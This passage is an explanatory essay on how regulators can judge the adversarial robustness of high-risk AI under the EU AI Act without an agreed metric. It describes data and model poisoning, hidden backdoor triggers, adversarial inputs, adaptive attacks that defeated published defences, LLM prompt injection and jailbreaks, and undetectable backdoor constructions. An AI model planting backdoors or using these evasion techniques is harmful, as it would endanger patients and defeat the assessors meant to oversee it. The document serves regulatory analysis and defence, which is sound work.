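# Judging the adversarial robustness of AI systems when regulators have no agreed metric

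## What the law requires and who decides whether it is met

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to make it resilient to attack. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act gives no figure for how resilient the system must be, and there is no accepted measure that could supply one. The technical standards that should add the detail are unfinished, but someone will still have to decide, for each system, whether the provider has done enough.

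A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Or its use may fall into one of the eight areas in Annex III, such as biometrics, education and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among its examples.

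### Attacks on an X-ray reader

Suppose a company builds a software tool that flags signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It starts with an image-recognition network that another organisation has trained and published, and trains it further on films from several hospitals. Clinics use the tool to screen large numbers of people. A doctor reads the flagged films first and may only glance at the others or not read them at all, so if the tool misses a case, an infectious person can go home untreated.

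An attacker could tamper with this tool while the company is still building it. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from to change its later behaviour. For example, someone with access to one hospital's archive could relabel several hundred tuberculous films as healthy, so that the tool learns to overlook that kind of shadow. Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component that a provider then builds into a system. An attacker could publish a doctored copy of the image-recognition network, which the company then downloads. The copy may carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The finished tool would then read every film normally except those with, say, a small white square in one corner, which it would report as clear.

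Attackers can manipulate inputs later, once clinics use the tool. A manipulated input, also called an adversarial example or evasion, is one that an attacker has altered so that a trained model gives a wrong or unwanted output. For example, a visa applicant who needs a clear chest film might have someone change the pixels of the digital image too slightly for a radiologist to notice, but enough that the tool reports nothing wrong.

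A model can also fail with no attacker involved. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of an upgrade to a new X-ray machine. The images no longer look like those the model learned from, so its outputs may change. The AI Act covers this kind of failure and the visa applicant's trick in separate paragraphs, with different wording.

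### Article 15

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the Act in July 2026 but left Article 15 unchanged. The article fits on a page in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Article 15(1) requires the system to maintain "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" consistently throughout its lifecycle. Article 15(2) requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to work with metrology institutes and similar bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. But the Commission need not adopt any benchmark, and no deadline applies.

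Whether or not a benchmark exists, Article 15(3) requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13(3) requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested it. The maker of the X-ray tool must therefore tell clinics what level of cybersecurity to expect, even though there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

Article 15(4) covers accidents. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, such as backup or fail-safe plans. The case of the new X-ray machine falls under this provision.

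Article 15(5) requires systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour or use by exploiting weaknesses. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning and manipulated inputs. The list also includes attacks on confidentiality, which try to extract the training data or the model itself, and "model flaws", a term for which Nolte and colleagues find no established counterpart in machine learning.

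Nolte and colleagues conclude from this division that what engineers call adversarial robustness is a matter of cybersecurity in the Act, while the Act's own term "robustness" concerns accidents. The drafting history supports this reading. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI put resilience to attack under "technical robustness", and a 2020 Commission white paper still grouped it with robustness. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, moved it to cybersecurity. Article 15(2) lists accuracy and robustness for measurement but not cybersecurity, so a benchmark for resistance to attack comes within the Commission's task only through the catch-all phrase "any other relevant performance metrics".

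Nolte and colleagues compare the two phrases, "as resilient as possible" for accidents and "resilient" for attacks, and infer a slightly lower standard for attacks, since a provider has less control over outsiders than over its own faults. That inference is open to doubt, because a court could as easily read a duty to be "resilient", without "as possible", as the stricter of the two. The next sentence of Article 15(5) is what softens the duty, because it ties the solutions to circumstances and risks.

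Their reading is better supported where it relies on the Act's rules for risk management. Article 9(5) allows residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place, if that risk is acceptable. Article 8(1) ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Nolte and colleagues argue that the law could hardly require more, because nobody can anticipate every type of attack and because attackers adapt to each defence, so even protection against a known attack cannot be guaranteed. For the X-ray tool, one successful attack in a laboratory therefore does not prove a breach of Article 15. The regulator has to ask how likely such an attack is in a clinic, what harm would follow and what the provider could reasonably have done about it.

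The Act also regulates systems, whereas most research on adversarial robustness tests models. A system includes the user interface, databases, network connections and any processing before and after the model runs. The company might leave its model fairly easy to fool and still protect the tool well, by accepting only images sent straight from the scanner with a valid digital signature, or by having a radiologist read a random sample of the films that the tool passed. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 calls for assessing each component separately and building the overall judgement from the results. They offer no rule for combining the results, and note that one component's protection may depend on another's.

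It is unclear whether a second human reading, such as the radiologist's sample, counts towards resistance to attack, because Article 15(4) mentions organisational measures but Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues think this uncertainty matters less than it might, because Article 26 obliges deployers, the organisations that use the system, to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions.

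The Act also does not define which weaknesses are "AI specific". Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that rules written by a human expert replace the AI model. If the weakness would disappear, it is AI specific. Poisoned training labels meet this test because the expert's rules are not learned from labels. A thief could still use a stolen password to get into the image archive after the swap, so that weakness is not AI specific.

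### From a legal goal to a CE marking

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act takes its conformity assessment regime from EU product safety law. They think this regime suits conventional systems better than AI agents, which act on their own over long sequences of steps, because it is based on the assumptions that a product has clear boundaries and that its risk is fairly stable. An AI system that reads X-rays fits both assumptions well.

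In that body of law, legislators write essential requirements, which set goals, and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. Article 15 is such a requirement. For the AI Act, the Commission sent a standardisation request to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards with experts from industry, academia and civil society. The request covers ten areas and lists robustness and cybersecurity separately. When a standard is ready, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A European standard requested and cited in this way is a harmonised standard for the purposes of the Act.

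Once a standard is cited, Article 40 gives products that follow it a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the products meet the law's requirements to the extent that the standard covers them. The European Commission, in its published answers on AI standards, describes this as shifting the burden of proof, since a public authority that doubts a product must then disprove its conformity. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the law. If a cybersecurity standard covered poisoning but not manipulated inputs, following it would give the X-ray company no presumption of conformity for attacks like the visa applicant's trick.

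Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one must set out in its quality management system how it will meet the requirements. If standards are late or fall short of the request, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications", provided it doesn't expect a suitable standard to be cited within a reasonable period. These carry the same presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them must justify its solution as at least equivalent.

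Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the law. The provider compiles technical documentation, the provider or an outside body assesses the system, and the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The marking is always the provider's own declaration, even where an outside body has issued a certificate. Certificates last at most five years for regulated products and four for Annex III systems. A "substantial modification" requires a fresh assessment, but a newly published attack does not count as one because the Act defines a modification as a change to the system. The provider must still take corrective action if it has reason to think the system no longer conforms. If a notified body finds that the system no longer conforms, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

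### Who carries out the assessment

The outside body is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment. It is usually a private testing or certification company. Article 43 determines which systems a notified body must assess.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1), where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
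| Biometric systems, where standards and common specifications are missing, or the provider has not applied them or has applied a standard only in part | A notified body |
| All other Annex III uses (points 2 to 8), such as hiring, credit and exam scoring | The provider alone |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, normally a notified body |
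| Products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft and machinery | The sector's own authorities and bodies; Article 15 does not apply directly |

Biometric systems here are those that identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their physical traits, or recognize emotions. If the Commission has restricted part of a standard it cites, the notified body examines only that part. A public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place when the system is for use by the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions.

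When no standard exists, a face-recognition provider must go to a notified body, but the maker of a hiring tool still assesses its own product, and no outsider checks the tool's resistance to attack before it reaches the market. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can require notified bodies to assess hiring tools and other non-biometric Annex III systems, but it must consider whether those bodies have the capacity.

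Regulated products follow their own sector's procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3) keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers cannot use the option until those standards or specifications exist.

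The X-ray tool is a medical device, and EU device law generally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software. That body will check compliance with Article 15 in the same procedure, using a single set of technical documentation. It may do so under its existing designation under device law if that designation included a check of certain requirements that the AI Act also sets. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Whether such bodies can judge resistance to attack is disputed.

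The tool's legal position could change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that this would free them from the Act's high-risk requirements but leave the Commission power to adopt specific rules later. The Omnibus made this move for machinery and, as a safeguard, requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For medical devices it kept both sets of rules in force, which was the Council's position and not Parliament's, according to the trade body MedTech Europe. The device proposal is still under negotiation, and a progress report by the Council of the European Union (2026) puts Parliament's vote in early 2027. A smaller change could come sooner, because a new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August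 2027 where product laws already give equivalent protection, and in those cases it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15.

### Cybersecurity certification as another route

A system can also be presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements without following any AI standard. Under Article 42(2), this presumption applies if the system has a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and the scheme's reference has been published in the Official Journal. The presumption holds only "in so far as" the certificate or statement covers those requirements.

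Because of that limiting phrase, a certificate for the X-ray tool might not be enough. If it covered access control, encryption and software updates but not manipulated images, the company would still have to show by other means that it had dealt with such images. Nolte and colleagues add that the two laws use different concepts of cybersecurity, since the 2019 law includes accidental causes of harm, which the AI Act assigns to robustness.

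The Omnibus added Article 42(3), which refers to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital components. A high-risk system that falls within that law's scope and meets the conditions in its Article 12(1) counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Article 42(3) does not limit this rule to what the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers, but Recital 19 of the Omnibus describes it as limited in that way. The recital also states that the relation between the two laws should stay as it was. The X-ray company cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices.

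### When the duties begin

Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Union said it delayed the rules because standards, common specifications and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

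Systems already on the market get more time. If the X-ray company lawfully sells one copy before 2 August 2028, it may go on selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. If it never does, the exemption could last indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

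### Five ways to judge without a metric

None of these procedures contains a test of resistance to attack. A notified body reviewing the X-ray tool's documentation, or a hiring-software company assessing itself, has to decide what is "appropriate" some other way. Regulators elsewhere have found several. Authorities that approve cars audit the process, checking whether the manufacturer has a working system for finding and treating cyber risks. Medical device regulators review an evidence file in which the manufacturer sets out who might attack and how, what it tested, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Banking supervisors expect independent challenge by people with the competence and authority to change the outcome, and limits on a model's use where doubts remain. Security certifiers rate the effort an attack takes by scoring the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker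 would need. In biometrics, specialists fix tests for each use, which require a face or fingerprint reader to keep its error rate under a stated limit against a set range of fakes.

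## Why no measure of robustness has been accepted

Regulators would not need these five approaches if a laboratory could measure an AI system's robustness and compare the result with a legal limit, as it does with a car's exhaust. Researchers have published robustness scores for about a decade, but later tests have often shown that the scores for manipulated inputs were too high. Researchers have almost no scores to publish for poisoning, because a tester can probe a finished model for years and still miss what an attacker planted in it.

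### Upper and lower bounds

Imagine that the X-ray company has 1,000 test films for which doctors have confirmed the right answer. Ordinary accuracy is the share that the model reads correctly. For robust accuracy, the tester also chooses a set of allowed changes. A common choice lets the attacker make each pixel lighter or darker by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice. The model gets credit for a film only if it reads every allowed version of that film correctly. Robust accuracy in this strict sense is accuracy under the worst allowed change:

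robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min { 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] : x′ ∈ C(xᵢ) }

Here n is the number of films, C(xᵢ) is the set of allowed versions of film i, yᵢ is the right answer and f(x′) is the model's answer. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a model that gets any allowed version of a film wrong scores 0 for that film.

Nobody can calculate exactly how often a model withstands every allowed change to its input. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 colour values. If every value can move by up to 8 steps either way, one photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. So testers run an attack, a program that searches for a version the model gets wrong, and count the pictures for which it finds none. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with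 popularising the term "robust accuracy" for accuracy under one such search with fixed settings. Published figures still give the share of test cases that a model gets right under a stated attack.

A figure obtained this way is an upper bound. Suppose the model reads 900 of the 1,000 unaltered films correctly, and the search finds alterations that make it misread 300 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 60%. A better search might defeat the model on another 250 films, but the first 300 would still count as failures, so further testing cannot raise the score. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of image models, presents its scores as upper bounds for this reason.

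Measured robustness can drop sharply under a stronger attack. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared small image models trained with reinforcement learning to conventionally trained ones. Under a common attack on CIFAR-10, the reinforcement-trained models kept an accuracy of about 56% and the conventional ones about 5%. Under a stronger attack, the figures were 16.71% and 15.42%. The advantage fell from about fifty points to just over one, but the two tests may have used different settings, so one test's figures should not be subtracted from the other's.

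A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size can alter the output. If a model reads 350 of the 1,000 films correctly and has this guarantee for each of those 350, its robust accuracy against changes of that size is at least 35%.

One way to get a guarantee for a large neural network is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible bound. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, has the model classify them all, and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the model gives the winning answer on a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than the following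 radius can alter the result:

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. An attacker who moves the original image by a distance d also moves every noisy copy by d. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case this lowers the winning answer's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). If d is 0.5, the share falls from 90% to about 61%, and the answer still wins. At 0.64 the share reaches 50% and the guarantee ends. The proof holds for any model that classifies the copies. In practice the program uses a cautious estimate of p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty.

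A radius of 0.64 is small. An attacker limited to it could change one pixel by 163 of the 255 steps, or every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale film by less than one step. The common benchmark, which allows 8 steps on every pixel, permits changes up to about eleven times that radius on the same film. A white square of 10 by 10 pixels in a black corner, like the backdoor trigger imagined earlier for the X-ray tool, is a change of size 10.

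More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A hospital would be reluctant to buy an X-ray reader that gave up so much ordinary accuracy for protection against changes this small. Programs that compute guarantees can also contain errors. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature synthesis by an independent researcher, cites work that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

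### Defences that failed when others tested them

Most defences come with no proof, and their inventors support them with test results. How reliable those results are depends largely on whether anyone has tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, all of which their inventors had claimed could resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the defences hid the information that attack programs usually follow but left the model's weak spots in place. Athalye and colleagues got round six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. They also described why test results are hard to interpret, which is that one successful attack is enough to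 discredit a defence, while its inventor has to show that no attack works.

Researchers responded by making adaptive testing normal. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then used existing techniques to defeat all thirteen recent defences they examined. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. But the inventors of almost all thirteen had already run adaptive attacks, and those attacks had been too weak. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence calls for a different one.

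In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The *RobustBench* leaderboard adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) then built better combinations of attacks and measured lower robust accuracy than the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences on the leaderboard. Such differences can be slight, but they show that most of those scores were still too high after specialists had standardised the test.

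Adversarial training has held up much better. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer for each attacked picture. Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the claims for the best-known version, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The standard test is reasonably dependable for image models trained this way, as long as the pixel changes are small. The scores that have fallen furthest are mainly those of cleverer defences with more ambitious claims.

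Purification defences add noise to an incoming image and then clean it over many steps to try to remove whatever an attacker put in. A thorough attack must account for every step, which used to need more computer memory than testers had, so they used approximations. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found a way to do the full calculation. One well-known purification defence had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 but kept 42.75% under their attack. A second defence, earlier reported at 54.90%, kept 6.08%.

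Du and colleagues also found that the score depended on how testers handled the random noise. The same picture can pass on one run and fail on the next, so they compared a single run per picture with the average of 50. For the first defence, averaging lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75% under their own attack, but raised it from 55.49% to 61.57% under an earlier attack. A provider could have cited a real test for any of these figures, or for the original 70.64%.

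A tester who attacks a model badly always makes it look more robust than it is, unlike a laboratory that tests exhaust badly, which may err in either direction. This bias makes robustness scores awkward as a legal measure. A provider that assesses its own hiring tool has a commercial reason to stop testing early, and a notified body has to judge the attacker's skill before it can interpret the score.

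### Language models and repeated attempts

If a hiring tool uses a large language model to read CVs, an applicant could hide an instruction to the model in their CV. This is called prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get material that the developer has told the model to refuse. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under stated conditions.

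In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated for language models what others had done for images. They took 12 recent defences, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero, and attacked each with methods adapted to it. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that stopped all but 1 or 2% of a fixed list of known attacks let through more than 95% of the adapted ones, and the best of four detection programs missed 71%. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Programs find better attacks on images than people do, but in 2025 people still found better attacks on language models, so running a standard program is not yet an adequate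 test.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. A regulator who has to decide what is "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" needs to know both.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, but the chance of success still rises with more of them. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi and Razavi-Far (2026) tested lightweight defences on two models, first with a fixed set of attacks and then with an attacker who had ten attempts. Attack success was between 8 and 40 percentage points higher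 in the second test. On one model, testing with the fixed set had also ranked two of the defences in the wrong order. On the model Qwen, most of the increase remained even when the attacker never saw the responses, which suggests that repeated attempts alone account for much of it. Their layered defence did best on both models, but the attacker still defeated it on up to 45% of the forbidden behaviours, and it refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests.

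Testers must also decide what counts as a successful attack. An image model's answer is either right or wrong, but testers have to judge whether a language model's reply is harmful, and they usually use another language model to do it. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which disputes that the field is making progress on language models, points out that many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one, and that attackers can fool the judges too. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models from companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft, and found that their ranking depended on how testers measured success and that their size did not predict how well they resisted attacks.

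Rando and colleagues point out that robustness is also hard to measure in practice because companies often offer their best models only over the internet and update them without notice. A hiring-software company that builds on such a model may test its product with one version and sell it with another.

### Why an exact score would still not settle the legal question

Even if better mathematics closed the gap between the two bounds, and the X-ray company could state that its model's robust accuracy was exactly 58%, that figure would hold only for the changes the tester had chosen to allow. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) examine robustness under the AI Act and argue that nobody can define the relevant changes universally, because they depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Protection against attack is crucial for a self-driving car, but may not matter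 to an epidemiologist who uses a model to forecast the spread of a virus. They also argue that the tolerable loss of performance depends on the use, and is smaller for clinical decisions.

The choice of measure affects which model looks best. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended image models against nine types of attack, such as small pixel changes, shifts in colour and slight distortions of shape, each at 20 strengths. Averaged over all the attacks, the models had made progress, but every model did worse than random guessing against the attack that worked best on it. The paper therefore gives one ranking by average and another by worst case. A regulator choosing between them would have to decide whether an attacker can pick the method, which is a judgement about the world rather than the model.

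Rankings of language models can change even without an attacker. *Brittlebench* (2026) made small, ordinary changes to the wording of test questions and found that a single type of change altered the ranking of six models in 63% of cases.

Attackers can also ignore the allowed set. The visa applicant who needs a clear chest film could submit a healthy friend's film instead of altering pixels. The model would read that film correctly, so its robust accuracy would not change, and a critic could fairly argue that a good score on the standard test understates the danger. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that any real intruder had used the model-guided searches on which most robustness research depends. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model were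 more practical. That finding concerns one field and rests on known incidents, and a successful attacker may leave no trace. A provider could still fairly use it to argue that a poor score overstates the danger.

Supporters of the standard test can reply that it sets a minimum. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small changes as necessary for robustness but not sufficient, and *RobustBench* comes with a warning that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. A model that fails when the changes are invisible is unlikely to cope with larger ones. This argument is convincing for models, but the AI Act regulates whole systems, so a low score is mainly a reason to ask the provider how an attacker would get an altered image past the system's other protections.

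None of these numbers has a legal meaning without two things that the test does not produce. The tester first needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. Someone then has to set an acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding whether a result is good enough.

### How much poison is enough

A tester can at least study manipulated inputs by sending altered images to the finished model and observing the results. Poisoning happens before the model is finished, and its effects may stay hidden until the attacker triggers them. Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties in defining, solving and evaluating security problems for language models, including deciding what counts as success, bounding the attack and reproducing results. Poisoning is the only one of the six research areas they examine that has all seven.

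An experiment on language models undermines the idea of limiting contamination as food regulators do, by requiring that less than some percentage of the training data come from sources an attacker could reach. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so larger models got more text, up to about 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each document trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

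The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1%. A rule that allowed that much poisoned text would permit about 155,000 documents of the same length, some 600 times as many as the attacker needed.

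Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models still behaved normally without the trigger, even when given a similar phrase, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

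The result is limited because the behaviours were simple and 13 billion parameters is small beside the strongest current models. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors, and the researchers did not test whether any of them would survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives. The figure of 250 also does not transfer to an X-ray classifier, which learns from far fewer items and in a different way. But the result still gives a reason to distrust percentages there. If the company doubles its collection of films, it should not assume that it has halved the danger from the one hospital whose archive an intruder can reach.

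### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a tester cannot find some backdoors by trying inputs, however many they try. The attacker they consider is whoever trains the model, such as a contractor or the publisher of a pre-trained network, rather than an outsider who slips in some data.

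The proof relies on digital signatures, the codes that banks and software companies use to show that a message is genuine. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The backdoored model has a built-in signature check. If an input carries a valid signature, hidden in details too fine to notice, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. For every other input, it gives exactly the same answer as a model without the backdoor. A tester who found an input on which the two models gave different answers would have forged a signature. If forging a signature is computationally infeasible, so is finding such an input, even for a tester who can compare the two models. The key holder can adapt almost any input to trigger the backdoor.

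The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the training, that the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, and that the signature scheme is secure. Cryptographers accept the last assumption for schemes in everyday use. The second is the most open to question, because a notified body may be able to ask for the model itself, and someone who examined its internals might notice the signature check.

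Goldwasser and colleagues have another construction for that case. A tester who sees the complete model and all the training data still cannot distinguish the model from a clean one by any feasible computation. The attacker leaves the training data clean and tampers only with the random numbers that the training program draws at the start. The proof needs a further cryptographic assumption and covers only certain simple models built on randomly chosen features, not the deep networks in commercial products. An attacker who just relabels films leaves cruder traces, and programs that look for backdoors do find some. But Nasr and colleagues count defences against poisoning and backdoors among those that later researchers have regularly broken, and given this theorem, a search that finds nothing cannot establish that a model has no backdoor.

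The theorem also affects robust accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker could build a model that no feasible test can tell from a robust one, even though every input can be slightly altered to fool it. An upper bound from testing could then be close to 100% when the true figure was zero. A certificate from randomised smoothing would still hold, because its proof assumes nothing about the underlying model, but it covers only triggers smaller than the certified radius, and the white square in the corner of the film is larger than that.

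### Guarantees by partition and vote

Certificates also exist for poisoning. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2021) split the training data into many separate groups, train one model on each and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each item to a group according to the item's own content, so a poisoned item that an attacker adds can reach only one model and change only one vote.

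Suppose the X-ray company trains 220 models in this way, and for a particular film 160 vote "tuberculosis" and 60 vote "clear". Each poisoned item can move at most one vote from "tuberculosis" to "clear", which narrows the lead of 100 by two. After 49 poisoned items the count could be 111 to 109, and after 50 a tie. So an attacker would need at least about 50 poisoned items to change the verdict on this film, whatever those items contain. If the attacker alters existing films instead of adding new ones, the number is about 25, because an altered film may move from one group to another and so affect two votes.

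This guarantee counts poisoned items in absolute numbers, as the experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests one should, but it reduces accuracy because each model sees so little data. With 22,000 films, each of the 220 models would learn from only 100. On a set of handwritten digits, where a model can learn a good deal from even a small sample, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test images against more than 500 added items. On the harder photographs of CIFAR-10, they could guarantee at least half against only nine. Training a large language model once takes months and great expense, so hundreds of separate training runs are not feasible.

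The company would also lose the guarantee if it started all 220 models from the same downloaded network, as such companies normally do. The certificate covers data poisoning but assumes that there has been no model poisoning, and a backdoor in the shared network could sway every model's vote.

Even where the certificate applies, it establishes only how many poisoned items a verdict can withstand. A regulator also wants to know how many there are, and finding that out means examining the hospitals, the archive and the people who had access to them.

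### What only records can establish

Testing the finished X-ray tool cannot answer that question. Someone has to check how many films each hospital supplied, who could edit the films or their labels, and whether the films that reached the training program were the ones that left the hospital. That last check is easy if the hospital computed a digital fingerprint of its files before sending them, and nearly impossible otherwise. A tolerance of 50 added items offers some reassurance if records show that the least secure hospital supplied 40 films and nobody else had access to the data, but little if that hospital supplied 4,000.

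A fingerprint of the pre-trained network can show that the company downloaded the copy the publisher released, which rules out a doctored copy from elsewhere. But checking whether the publisher was honest, or had itself trained on poisoned data, requires the publisher's records, which the company may never see. Researchers can also plant their own poison to test whether a provider's defences catch it, but this does not show whether an attacker had already planted some.

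In the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker uses clean training data, so records of the data alone would not reveal the attack. To detect it, an assessor would need the training code, the order in which the program used the data and the source of its random numbers, and would have to repeat at least part of the training to see whether it produces the same model. This is feasible for an X-ray classifier, but only if the company decided before training began to keep those records.

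## Audit the process: the precedent of automotive cybersecurity

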